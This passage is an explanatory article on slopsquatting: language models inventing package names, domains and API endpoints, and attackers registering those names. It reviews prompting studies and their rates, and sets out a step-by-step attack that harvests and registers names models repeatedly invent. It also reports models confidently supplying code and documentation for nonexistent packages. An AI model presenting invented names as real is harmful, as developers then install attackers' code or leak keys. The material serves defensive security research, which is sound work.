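# Invented packages, web addresses and API endpoints: why names produced by language models need checking

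## How an invented name becomes a security problem

Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a name that AI language models tend to make up, so that people who trust a model's answer receive whatever the registrant has put there. The best-studied case concerns software packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers install by name. A model that helps someone write a program may recommend a package that does not exist, and an attacker who notices can publish one under that name. Web domains, code repositories and API endpoints, the addresses through which programs exchange data, carry a similar risk. Security researchers usually call these names "hallucinated". A plainer term is "invented", meaning that a model presented the name as real but it did not exist when the model wrote it.

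This can happen without a flaw in anyone's software. When someone enters a package name or web address, the computer fetches whatever that name currently points to, and whoever controls the name decides what that is.

### How a name leads to a resource

Software packages are stored in registries, public services that map package names to code. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a developer types `pip install requests`, the install tool sends the name "requests" to PyPI, downloads a suitable version, and does the same for every other package that package depends on. SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for software supply chain security, traces a family of attacks to this practice of identifying packages by name alone.

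*ConfuGuard* (2025), a research project on deceptive package names, counted more than 8 million packages across seven registries in January 2025. Package names include the publisher's name in some of those registries, but not in the ones *ConfuGuard* calls "flat". PyPI is flat, so the name "requests" doesn't show who wrote the package. npm allows either form.

PyPI and npm give unclaimed names to whoever registers them first. Opening an account requires an email address (and, on PyPI, a second login step) but no proof of identity. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes uploads to such repositories as anonymous and without rigorous oversight. This openness is deliberate and is a large part of why the registries hold so much free code.

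Installing a package can also run its code. An npm package can include a script that the install command runs automatically, and a Python package that arrives as source code runs a build script. Some install tools now block these scripts until the user allows them, but the package's code still runs the first time a program loads it. Either way, the code usually runs with the user's permissions, so it can read their files, including any saved passwords and keys to company servers.

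Web addresses work through the domain name system, or DNS. When a program opens `api.example.com`, DNS returns the numeric address of the machine behind that name and the program connects to it. Whoever rents `example.com` decides where that name leads, along with every name that ends in it. If a model makes up a domain that nobody rents, the lookup fails, and anyone can then rent it, often for a few dollars a year. A made-up name beneath a company's own domain is a different matter, because only the company can create it. (Some hosting platforms are an exception: they let customers pick names beneath the platform's domain, so an invented one may be free for the taking.)

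GitHub, the largest host of source code, uses addresses of the form owner/repository. Only the owner can add repositories under the owner's name, so an invented repository under a real company's name leads to a "not found" page unless the company creates it. If the model has made up the owner too, an outsider can open an account under that name and create the repository. An invented name becomes a security risk when it is registrable, meaning that any outsider can claim it under the rules of the registry, domain system or platform.

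### Why a model writes a wrong name so fluently

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It does not look anything up unless its operator has connected it to a tool such as a web search. It produces real and invented package names by the same process, and an invented name looks just as credible as a real one.

Python package names are easy to get wrong because the name on a program's import line need not match the package's name on PyPI. To use OpenCV, a popular image-processing library, a programmer writes `import cv2` but installs it with `pip install opencv-python`. No rule connects the two names, so people learn them from the documentation. OpenCV is famous enough that both will appear many times in a model's training text. For an obscure library, the import line may appear a few times and the install command never. The model is then most likely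 to repeat the import name or to build a plausible-looking one on the pattern of other packages, with "python-" at the front or "-client" at the end.

Bar Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, suspected that the model recommended nonexistent packages because it was guessing from the names of GitHub projects or remembering packages that had since vanished. Later evidence gives the second explanation little support. In a large test that Gooding (2025) summarised in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, only 0.17% of the invented names matched packages removed from PyPI between 2020 and 2022. More often, the model confused languages and recommended to a Python programmer a name that exists only on npm.

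Newer models still guess, though some do so far more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 factual questions and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's previous GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

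These percentages are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is a little under 5% of the whole test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which the firm calculates by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Together with its 50% rate, that implies roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. So Opus apparently knew more than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A user who judges a model by how often it is right learns little about how often it gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

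The rate has not fallen steadily. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% to 51% when GPT-6 Astra arrived, on an older version of the test. On the current version, the rate for OpenAI's top model rose from 50% to 59% between October and November.

These figures show that, when relying on memory alone, several of the strongest models available in late 2026 still guess on half or more of the questions they cannot answer. They do not give a rate for invented package names. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the questions cover 42 topics, only one of which is software engineering, and the models answer without tools. A coding assistant that can search a registry is in a better position than these models.

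### Four things that can lie behind a name

Suppose a model has written a name and somebody is about to use it. There are four possibilities.

| The name is | Installing it as a package | Opening it as a web address |
|---|---|---|
| correct | brings the intended code | reaches the intended service |
| absent | stops with an error | fails, or leads to a "not found" page |
| real but unintended | brings a stranger's package, perhaps harmless | reaches an unrelated site |
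| held by an attacker | brings the attacker's code, with no error | reaches the attacker's server, with no error |

An invented name produces an error message only while it is unregistered, and that error is the user's only automatic protection. Once someone registers the name, the same answer from the same model leads to a successful install, though nothing has changed on the user's side. A developer who got an error on Monday may take Tuesday's success as a sign that the problem has gone away.

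A real but unintended package is harder to notice than an error because it installs normally, and the problem appears only later, when the code does not match the model's description. Often the only result is an hour of confusion, but the user now depends on code that a stranger wrote and nobody deliberately chose.

A tool can compare every name a model writes with the registry's list and reject those that are missing. This existence check shows only that something is registered under the name, so a name that an attacker has already registered will pass. Spracklen and colleagues therefore call the belief that such a check can fully prevent these attacks a dangerous misconception. The user needs an identity check, which gives evidence that whatever is registered under the name comes from the party the user meant. That evidence is harder to get, and attackers can forge some of what people usually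 rely on. Spracklen and colleagues mention convincing description pages, fake documentation and GitHub repositories that imitate legitimate projects.

### The attack, step by step

For packages, the attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker puts ordinary programming questions to a model, by the hundred if need be, and collects the package names in the answers.
2. A lookup on the registry shows which of those names nobody has published.
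3. The attacker asks the same questions again and keeps the names that return. Many do; a name that a model produced only once would make a poor trap.
4. The attacker publishes a package under one of these names, with harmful code inside and a plausible description on the outside.
5. Somewhere else, a developer asks a similar question, and the model writes the same name.
6. The developer runs the install command. An agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as a terminal so that it carries out steps itself, may run it with nobody watching.

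The attacker needs no access to the victim, the model or the company that built it. The steps up to publication cost little and can be done at any pace. The attacker then has to wait, and the attack fails if the model's next version stops producing the name, the registry removes the package, or the developer checks the name.

Lanyado demonstrated the whole sequence in 2023. He asked the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT which npm package connects to a certain database. The model named one that was not on npm, and he published a package under that name. In a fresh conversation, a simulated victim asked a similar question, received the same name and installed the package. During installation, a script in the package sent the machine's name and a folder path to Lanyado's server. Because he played both attacker and victim, the demonstration shows that each step works but not how often real developers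 would install such a package.

An attacker can exploit an invented web domain in much the same way, except that the last steps need a website or server instead of a package. A phantom domain is one that a model invents and that an attacker has registered or could register.

An invented package brings foreign code into a program, whereas an invented address sends data out. Many programs call an online service's interface (its API) through an endpoint, which is a web address and method, and they normally attach a secret key to each request to identify the caller. If a model writes an endpoint on a phantom domain, the first request gives the domain's owner the key and any customer records or documents it contains. Even if the reply is an error, the data has already been sent. A mistake in a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends data whenever some event occurs, is worse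 in one respect because the service keeps sending data after a single mistake in the settings. Encryption does not help, since the owner of a phantom domain can obtain a valid certificate for it.

The two kinds of harm can overlap. Malicious packages commonly steal data, and a false server can return a file for the program to run. But inspecting code before installation doesn't help when the mistake is one line containing the wrong address, because nothing is being installed.

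### Two older attacks on names

Attackers were exploiting names long before language models began inventing them. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package or website and waits for people to type it by mistake. Defenders can predict these misspellings as easily as attackers can. *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) presents a tool that generates likely misspellings of a package name and checks which ones exist. For lodash, a widely used npm package, the tool found at least three that were already registered, including one that begins with the digit 1 instead of the letter l.

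Searches that compare spellings miss most invented names. According to Gooding, only 13% of those in the large test were one-character slips, and nearly half bore little resemblance to any real package. Careful typing is no defence either, because a user may copy the invented name exactly as the model gave it.

Dependency confusion exploits names that are real but private. Companies keep internal packages on their own registries, and many set up their install tools to search the public registry as well. An outsider who learns an internal name, perhaps from a file the company published by accident, can upload a public package with the same name. If the tool finds both, it may take the one with the higher version number, as Pratt explains in *Slopsquatting*, and the outsider can make that number as high as he likes. The security researcher Alex Birsan made the technique famous in February 2021.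 According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), he had used it to get into more than 35 large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the weakness. In December 2022 an attacker used the same technique against PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

Dependency confusion requires the attacker to learn the name of a company's internal package, which is often poorly protected, whereas in slopsquatting anyone can get the name by prompting the model. The two attacks can also combine. If a model has learned an internal package name from leaked code, it may suggest that name to someone outside the company, whose computer checks only the public registry. That person will find either no package or whatever an attacker has published under the name.

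### Where the warning came from

OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model trained to write code, discussed the chance that such a model would suggest harmful packages and rated the risk as low. That was defensible when few people took installation advice from a model. But by mid-2023 ChatGPT had millions of users, and many programmers were asking it what they used to look up on question-and-answer sites.

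Lanyado, then a researcher at the security company Vulcan Cyber, published his warning on 6 June 2023. He had put 428 popular programming questions to GPT-3.5, and more than 120 of the answers included at least one package that did not exist. He called the technique "AI package hallucination" and argued that it would be harder to spot than typosquatting, which security tools could already look for. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, his March 2024 follow-up, tested more models and described a decoy registration, in which he published a harmless package under an invented name to see who would install it.

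In April 2025, Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined "slopsquatting" by combining "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "typosquatting". Andrew Nesbitt, who runs the package database Ecosyste.ms, spread the term in a post online, and Gooding's article of 8 April brought it to a wider audience of developers. Researchers who study the models' side of the problem still tend to write "package hallucination", which fits their work better because they count the names that models invent whether or not anyone registers them.

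## Prompting experiments on package names

Lanyado's 2023 demonstration showed that a model can produce a package name that an attacker could exploit by registering it, but not how often this happens or whether attackers can predict the names. Researchers have since studied both questions with similar methods. They ask a model thousands of programming questions, collect the package names in its answers and look each one up in the registry. The rates they report depend on how they collect the names and which denominator they use, so two careful studies can get very different figures for the same model.

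### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the large test that Gooding summarised, examined 16 models that write code, and most later work builds on it. The paper won an award at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but its models came from a leaderboard dated January 2024. Its rates are therefore out of date, although other researchers still use its questions and much of its method.

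Three of the models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which the paper calls commercial. The other 13, including CodeLlama, DeepSeek and Mistral, were open models, which anyone can download and run.

Half of the questions came from the programming help site Stack Overflow. The researchers chose 240 topics and took the 20 most upvoted questions on each from 2023 and the 20 most upvoted from all earlier years. For the other half, they had a language model turn each description in a set of popular PyPI and npm packages into a request for code that does the same job. This gave 19,200 questions per language. All 16 models answered the Python questions and 14 answered the JavaScript ones, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

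It was harder to work out which packages a sample needed. The import lines are little help, because they name modules, the files or folders of code inside a package, and a module's name need not match its package's (as with OpenCV). Two packages can even use the same module name. PyPI has both a package called PyJWT and a package called jwt, for example, and each installs a module named `jwt`. Someone who sees only `import jwt` can't tell which of the two the program needs. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import lines and obtained package names in three other ways:

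1. They searched each answer for a `pip install` or `npm install` command. Only about 7% of the answers contained one.
2. They gave the code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it required, as a developer might after seeing a "module not found" error.
3. They repeated the original question and asked which packages would help to solve it.

They then compared every name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024 and counted any missing name as invented.

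The models mentioned 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. Many of the invented names were repeated, and 205,474 were distinct. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, while the smallest CodeLlama model reached 26.12% and 35.71%. On average, the models invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%).

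Spracklen and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound, because an attacker might have registered some of the invented names before January 2024, and those names would have counted as real. But part of their design probably raised the rates. When they asked a model which packages would help with a question, they required its reply to begin with a package name. Many Stack Overflow questions need no package, and a model that has to name one anyway may well make one up. Consistent with this, 15 of the 16 models invented a larger share of Python package names for the Stack Overflow questions than for the questions based on real packages. For one CodeLlama model, the shares were 28.56% and 15.22%.

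The models wrote install commands without being asked, so these commands give a partial check on whether the researchers' prompts led the models to invent packages. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of invented packages in the commands was 3.77%, almost the same as its overall Python rate. The smallest CodeLlama's was 16.15%, well below its overall Python rate of 26.12%. This supports the overall figure for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, but some of the weaker models' inventions seem to have come from the way the researchers asked.

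### How far an attacker can predict the names

An attacker needs names that come back. To see how often they do, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had already led to an invented name and put each to the model ten more times. They did this for four models, in Python only. The same invented name came back in all ten answers in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. It came back more than once in 58% of cases, which leaves only about 15% that returned between two and nine times. Most invented names were thus either stable or accidental, and a handful of repeated questions is enough to tell which. (In a later summary for a wider audience, Spracklen and colleagues give rounder figures of 45% for names that always returned and 60% for names that returned at least once.)

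These percentages apply only to questions that had already produced an invented name, so they don't mean that 43% of all answers are predictably wrong. They may also not carry over fully to ordinary use. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package lists at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same reply each time. If they kept that setting for the repetition test, a chat assistant with more variable output would repeat invented names less often.

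A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and raising a setting called temperature makes it choose the less probable pieces more often. All four models produced invented package names more often at higher temperatures. For the OpenAI models, the increase was slight between 0 and 1, the range in which most products run, and steep between 1 and 2. At 2, their maximum, the rate was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The open models accept values up to 5, and at 5 they produced more invented names than real ones.

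Spracklen and colleagues tried three common ways of stopping a model from making unlikely choices. One allows only the few most probable pieces of text, another allows only the most probable pieces that together reach a set total probability, and the last excludes any piece much less probable than the top one. None reduced the rate of invented names, and the average rate rose slightly, by 1.16%. This suggests that unlikely choices are not the whole cause, which fits the repetition test. A name that returns ten times out of ten is probably the model's first choice, so removing less likely options does not remove it.

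Of the distinct invented names, 81% were produced by no more than one of the 16 models. Even models from the same family, such as the three from OpenAI, mostly made up different names. An attacker who wanted to reach the users of a particular model therefore had to prompt that model.

Few of the invented names were misspellings of popular packages, so attackers could not simply guess them that way. Of the invented Python names, 37.9% were three to five single-character changes away from the nearest real name, and 48.6% were six or more away. Some came from confusion between languages, as 8.7% of the invented Python names were real packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. Only 0.8% were real packages in the registries of eight other languages combined.

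### Two ways to state a rate

Spracklen and colleagues report a mention-level rate, the number of invented package names divided by the number of package names a model mentions. Other researchers prefer a generation-level rate, the share of answers that contain at least one invented package name. Suppose a model gives ten answers with four package names in each, and one of the 40 names is invented. The mention-level rate is 2.5% and the generation-level rate is 10%. The generation-level rate can be the lower of the two if many answers contain no package names.

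Early estimates of how often models invent package names differed widely. Spracklen and colleagues note that Lanyado's rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were four to six times as high as theirs. Part of the difference comes from the unit of measurement, because Lanyado counted answers rather than individual packages, at least in his 2023 test.

Researchers can also calculate a rate for each question and average those rates, so that an answer with twenty package names counts no more than an answer with one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives both this average and the pooled mention-level rate for eight models in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. For DeepSeek's model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the pooled rate over all four languages was 39.2% and the average per question was 21.9%.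 The pooled rate was higher because answers with many package names evidently had a larger share of invented ones.

Differences in method can even reverse a comparison between two models. DeepSeek's models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters appear in both this test and the 2024 baseline. Spracklen and colleagues found that the smaller model invented package names less often in Python, at 13.63% against 16.61%. In the 2026 test, the smaller model had a pooled Python rate of 35.6% and the larger one 12.6%. Both results may be correct, but a rate from one study is a poor guide to how a model would score in another.

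### Other languages, larger models and better programmers

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust. They combined 13 tasks with seven ways of opening a request and ran each combination five times, which gave 455 answers per model and language. They then reported the share of answers that included an invented package. All the models invented packages. Python had the highest median rate and the highest single rate, 46.15% for one model. Three models exceeded 40% in Rust, and none did in JavaScript.

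Spracklen and colleagues also found that models that write better code tend to invent fewer packages. The correlation between the rate at which a model invented packages and its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, was −0.79, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship. This association is strong but rests on only 11 models. They note that the best success rate on such problems rose from 25% in 2021 to 96% by April 2024. Once nearly every leading model scores close to the maximum, the score can't be used to tell which ones invent names.

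Two features of the design may have raised the measured rates. Krishna and colleagues took names only from import lines, so a correct import could count as an invention if its package has a different name. Some of their tasks also concerned products that do not exist, and a model that goes along with such a request has to invent something.

Rust is a good example of how much the collection method matters. Its packages are called crates, and its registry is crates.io. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They classed 22.23% of 48,494 crate references as invented, ranging from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus. Taken at face value, these figures mean that some of the strongest models of 2025 did as badly in Rust as open models had done in Python and JavaScript a year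 or two earlier.

But much of that figure does not concern packages. The researchers counted any unfamiliar name at the beginning of a path in the code, and 45.47% of the supposed inventions were parts of Rust's standard library, such as its `thread` module, which need no installation. Without them, the rate would be about 12%. Some may not be errors, since a program that imports `std::thread` on one line may correctly write `thread::spawn` on the next. Five of the ten most frequent "invented crates" are ordinary Rust names with an extra letter t in front, which looks very much like a tab character that the collecting program misread.

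The security risk is also less direct in Rust. Mentioning a crate in the code does not download it, because the developer must first add it to the project's settings file. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and reasonably treat the false references as an early sign of confusion about dependencies.

Some of their other results differ from the 2024 baseline. After they removed the standard-library names, 86.48% of the remaining invented names were within five character changes of a real crate, whereas only about half of the invented Python names had been that close. Temperature made no significant difference. The collection method may play a part here too. About a third of the invented names lacked a hyphen that the nearest real crate has, and Rust's names for data types also run words together, so the program may have mistaken some types for crates.

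The evidence is divided on whether larger models invent fewer package names, so size is at best a rough guide. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that the larger model in each family had a rate 16 to 21 percentage points lower than the smaller one. Zheng and colleagues found no relationship between size and rate across ten sizes in three families, from half a billion to 236 billion parameters. In the 2024 baseline, the CodeLlama model with 34 billion parameters invented more than the one with 13 billion, in both languages.

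### Five newer models and a change of method

The newest measurement of invented package names comes from Churilov (2026), an independent researcher who repeated the 2024 experiment with recent models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. In April 2026 he put the same questions to DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. He gives their release dates as October 2025 to March 2026, although Gemini 2.5 Pro is older. Each model answered each question once, for a total of 199,840 answers. The fees came to about $1,160, and Churilov points out that an attacker could run a similar sweep for the same money.

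The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures. It gives rates between 3.63% and 5.02% of mentions, while versions one to three gave rates between 4.62% and 6.10%. The drop of about a fifth reflects better checking, since the models' answers are the same. The earlier range is still in circulation. OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for the security of open-source software, printed it in the programme for a talk on 6 October.

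In the earlier versions, Churilov compared the names with package lists that Spracklen and colleagues published alongside their study. Those lists were older than the answers, so packages published in the meantime looked invented. For version four he queried the live registries on 7 and 8 November 2026, using two separate lookup services for each registry. He classed a name as absent only if both services returned "not found" in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

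A package found in a November lookup may not have existed in April, so Churilov also recorded when each existing package first appeared. He removed a name from the count of invented names only if its package already existed when the model wrote the name.

Import lines caused most of the overcounting. Unlike Spracklen and colleagues, Churilov took names from import lines as well as install commands, and in earlier versions he treated module names as package names. A correct program containing `import cv2` could therefore count against the model. In version four he used a published table that matches common module names with their packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 he removed, 189 were module names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and 12 were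 unclear cases or variant spellings.

The correction is incomplete. The table covers about 1,157 module names, so rarer mismatches still count as inventions. Churilov's program also misses some inventions, because it reads only the first package in a `pip install` command and does not recognise several other install tools.

| Model | Invented, % of mentions | Affected, % of answers | Python, % of mentions | JavaScript, % of mentions | Refused, % of questions |
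|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 31.51 |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among its package mentions (5.02%) but the lowest share of answers containing at least one invented name (2.15%). It mentioned packages roughly 19,600 times, and 982 of those mentions were of invented names. These appeared in about 860 of its answers to 39,969 questions.

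The second figure is low largely because of refusals. GPT-5.4-mini returned no usable code for 31.51% of the questions, and a refusal contains no package names, so it counts as unaffected. Without the refusals, about 27,400 answers remain, of which 860 (3.1%) are affected. On that basis GPT-5.4-mini falls in the middle of the group, with Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest at about 2.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at about 3.7%. The remaining gap between 3.1% and 5.02% exists because many answers with code mention no package.

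The word "refusal" may be a little misleading, because Churilov includes replies that are empty or say "none", which is a sensible response to a Stack Overflow question that needs no code. He also ran GPT-5.4-mini with the least possible reasoning to save money, and did not test whether more reasoning would have led to fewer refusals or fewer invented names.

The generation-level rate is more useful to a developer. With these models, two or three questions in every hundred returned at least one package that did not exist. Only the mention-level rate can be compared with the 2024 results, because Spracklen and colleagues published only that rate.

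Churilov concludes from that comparison that the best model of 2026 is practically level with the best of 2024, at 3.63% against 3.59%. But 3.59% is GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone, and its rate over both languages was 3.76%. All five newer models did better than GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00% in JavaScript, but worse than both GPT-4 Turbo and the original GPT-4 in Python. Most of the 2024 models had done worse in JavaScript than in Python, and that order is now reversed.

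Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are less regular than npm's and leave more ways to build a plausible wrong name. A difference in method could also explain some of the reversal. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo mentioned more than three packages per question because the researchers kept asking it for lists. Churilov only collected the names that appeared in the answers, and GPT-5.4-mini mentioned about one for every two questions. Names that a model lists on request are a different sample from names that appear in its code, and module names affect only the second. The safest conclusion is that leading models in 2026 invented package names at a rate of a few per cent, as the best models had two years before, and that DeepSeek's open model was no longer far behind.

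### Names that all five models invent

Together, the five models invented 2,282 distinct package names, and 104 of these came from all five. Of the shared names, 88 were for PyPI and 16 for npm. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names, but 26 of the names in the underlying data turned out to come only from correct import lines.

The 104 shared names are less than 5% of the distinct invented names, but the models repeated them so often that they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. The 2024 finding that 81% of invented names came from only one model each therefore doesn't show how often users see shared names. Most distinct names are ones that a single model produced once or twice, while a large part of what users see can come from a small set that the models share. An attacker who registers one of those shared names could reach customers of four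 different companies.

Outsiders cannot register all of these names. Socket, a company that monitors packages for malicious code, reviewed the npm names on the earlier list. Based on its findings, outsiders could register 12 of the 16 npm names on the current list. The other four begin with a prefix that belongs to the makers of Ember, a web framework. PyPI's security staff found that 41 of the Python names on the earlier list could be registered, but the list has since changed and Churilov does not give a new figure.

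He offers two explanations for the overlap. The companies train their models on much of the same public text, so if tutorials keep referring to a package by an informal name, every model may learn it. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. For example, Ember's documentation refers to parts of the framework by names that look exactly like npm package names, but those parts come inside one main package and can't be installed separately. Nobody has directly tested either explanation.

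Of the 104 shared names, 54 are a single character away from a registered package. PyPI now holds about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a random plausible name has a good chance of being close to a real one even without a typing mistake. Churilov had earlier used a limit of two characters but dropped it because it matched 81 of the names, too many to be informative.

### Where the newest figures may mislead

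Churilov reused the 2024 questions so that he could compare the results directly, but some of the newer models may have seen the questions in training. Spracklen and colleagues had made them public by January 2025, and the Stack Overflow half had been online for longer, usually with answers attached. If the models had seen the questions, the results would overstate how well they do on new ones.

The questions are also out of date. Spracklen and colleagues divided them into recent topics, meaning those from 2023, and older ones. They found that models invented about 10% more package names on the recent topics, and attributed this partly to the models' ignorance of anything published after their training. Churilov found the same pattern in 2026, with a rate of 3.10% for the Stack Overflow questions from 2023 and 2.28% for the older ones, even though the newer models' training data must extend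 well beyond 2023. Perhaps the 2023 questions cover less common subjects, since they were selected from only one year's questions. The questions don't cover packages that appeared in 2025 or 2026, and models might invent names more often when asked about those.

None of the five models could search the web, consult a registry or run the install command. A coding assistant with those tools may find that a package is missing and correct its answer before the developer sees it, or it may guess again. Churilov did not test this, and his rates describe what a model writes from memory on its first attempt.

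It is also uncertain which model was answering under the DeepSeek label. DeepSeek's service does not let customers fix a version, and during the same period it returned an identifier for a newer model, V4 Flash. Two of the other four models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, are their makers' smaller and cheaper ones. Haiku still did better than the larger Sonnet. Churilov first attributed this to extra reasoning, but withdrew that explanation when he found that his program had never switched the extra reasoning on.

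### Questions that already contain a false name

In all these experiments the model has to come up with a name itself. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, instead put a made-up name in the question and checked whether the model objected. A typical request asks for help using a nonexistent npm package to clean up user-entered text. They tested 17 open models released between 2023 and 2026.

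Most models supplied code for packages that don't exist, doing so in 94% of cases for npm packages, 87% for Rust crates and 63% for Python modules. They went wrong only 14% of the time when the name was a misspelling of a real package, so a false name is more likely to go uncorrected when it isn't an obvious misspelling. Even among models with at least 80 billion parameters, the combined rate for npm and Rust was 85%. MiniMax-M3, the best of the 17 models overall, still supplied code for half of those requests.

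These percentages do not measure how often a model would invent a name unprompted, so they are not comparable with Churilov's 3.63% to 5.02%. They also rest on few examples, with just 12 requests for npm and 10 for Rust, although each went to all 17 models. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if the model wrote the code, even if it first warned that the package might not exist.

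A developer may copy an invented package name from one model's answer, or from a document that a colleague wrote with a model's help, and then ask a second model how to use it. The second model is likely to provide an install command and several paragraphs of documentation. In one case MiniMax-M3 described a nonexistent package as a Microsoft library, which would reassure most readers. The wording of the request also affected the results. Across the whole test, which also included impossible algorithms and other false premises, models failed on 64% of requests that asked for an example for internal documentation and on 43% of those from someone who claimed to be learning the language.

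*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a much smaller test in which a coding model, running on a local machine, accepted made-up names less often. When asked for ten made-up Python packages, it used one name as given, replaced three with other doubtful names and switched to real packages for the other six. Ten requests to one model can't overturn the larger study, but they suggest that behaviour differs between set-ups.

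Both papers also show that counting only names missing from the registry overlooks wrong recommendations that happen to match an existing package. Dasu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI does have a package of that name, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015, so an experiment that counts only missing names would score the recommendation as correct. In *Names Can Hurt*, a detector that also looked for suspicious details flagged 21.7% of 823 package names, and about half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI. Some of those were surely harmless, since the detector treated a familiar library's short name as suspicious.

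### Models released since

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence on somewhat later models concerns version numbers. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* describes a test in which models recommended upgrades for about 37,000 existing packages. In about one case in four, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had proposed a version that did not exist. The best of a newer group, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, did so in about one case in 16.

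Much of that improvement came from caution, as the share of cases in which a model advised keeping the current version rose from about 17% to about 33% over the same period. Sonatype sells the live package data that it recommends as the remedy, so it has an interest in stressing the errors models make without such data. But GPT-5.4-mini showed a similar pattern, with refusals lowering the share of answers that contained an invented name. In both cases, the error rate is hard to interpret without the share of questions that the model declined.

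The newest models may not all fall within Churilov's narrow range. When Artificial Analysis tested them on general factual questions, they guessed on between 4% and 59% of the questions they failed, depending on the model. If package names follow the same pattern, the choice of model could matter more at the end of 2026 than it did among Churilov's five models in April.

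## Prompting experiments on web addresses

Researchers test web addresses much as they test package names, but the results are harder to interpret. Outsiders can register many missing package names, whereas most missing web addresses are on domains that somebody already owns, where only the owner can put anything.

### Which parts of an address an outsider can claim

In the address `https://login.example.com/account/reset`, the hostname is `login.example.com`, which reads from right to left. The organisation that runs `.com` lets people rent names under it, such as `example.com`, and a rented name is called a registered domain. (Some endings have two parts, so a British firm may rent `example.co.uk`.) Anything further left, here `login`, is a subdomain, which only the renter can create. The part after the hostname, `/account/reset`, is the path. DNS uses only the hostname to find the server,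 which then returns a page or an error.

An outsider can therefore claim an invented address only if nobody has registered its domain. The owner of `example.com` controls the subdomain `login.example.com`, but `login-example.com` is a separate domain, which anybody can register if nobody else has. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how language models judge domain names, gives `example-login.test` as an example of a hyphenated name. Criminals use names like this for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or other information.

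The exception for shared platforms extends to paths. Google Sites, for example, lets anyone with an account publish pages under `sites.google.com`.

### Login pages for 50 brands

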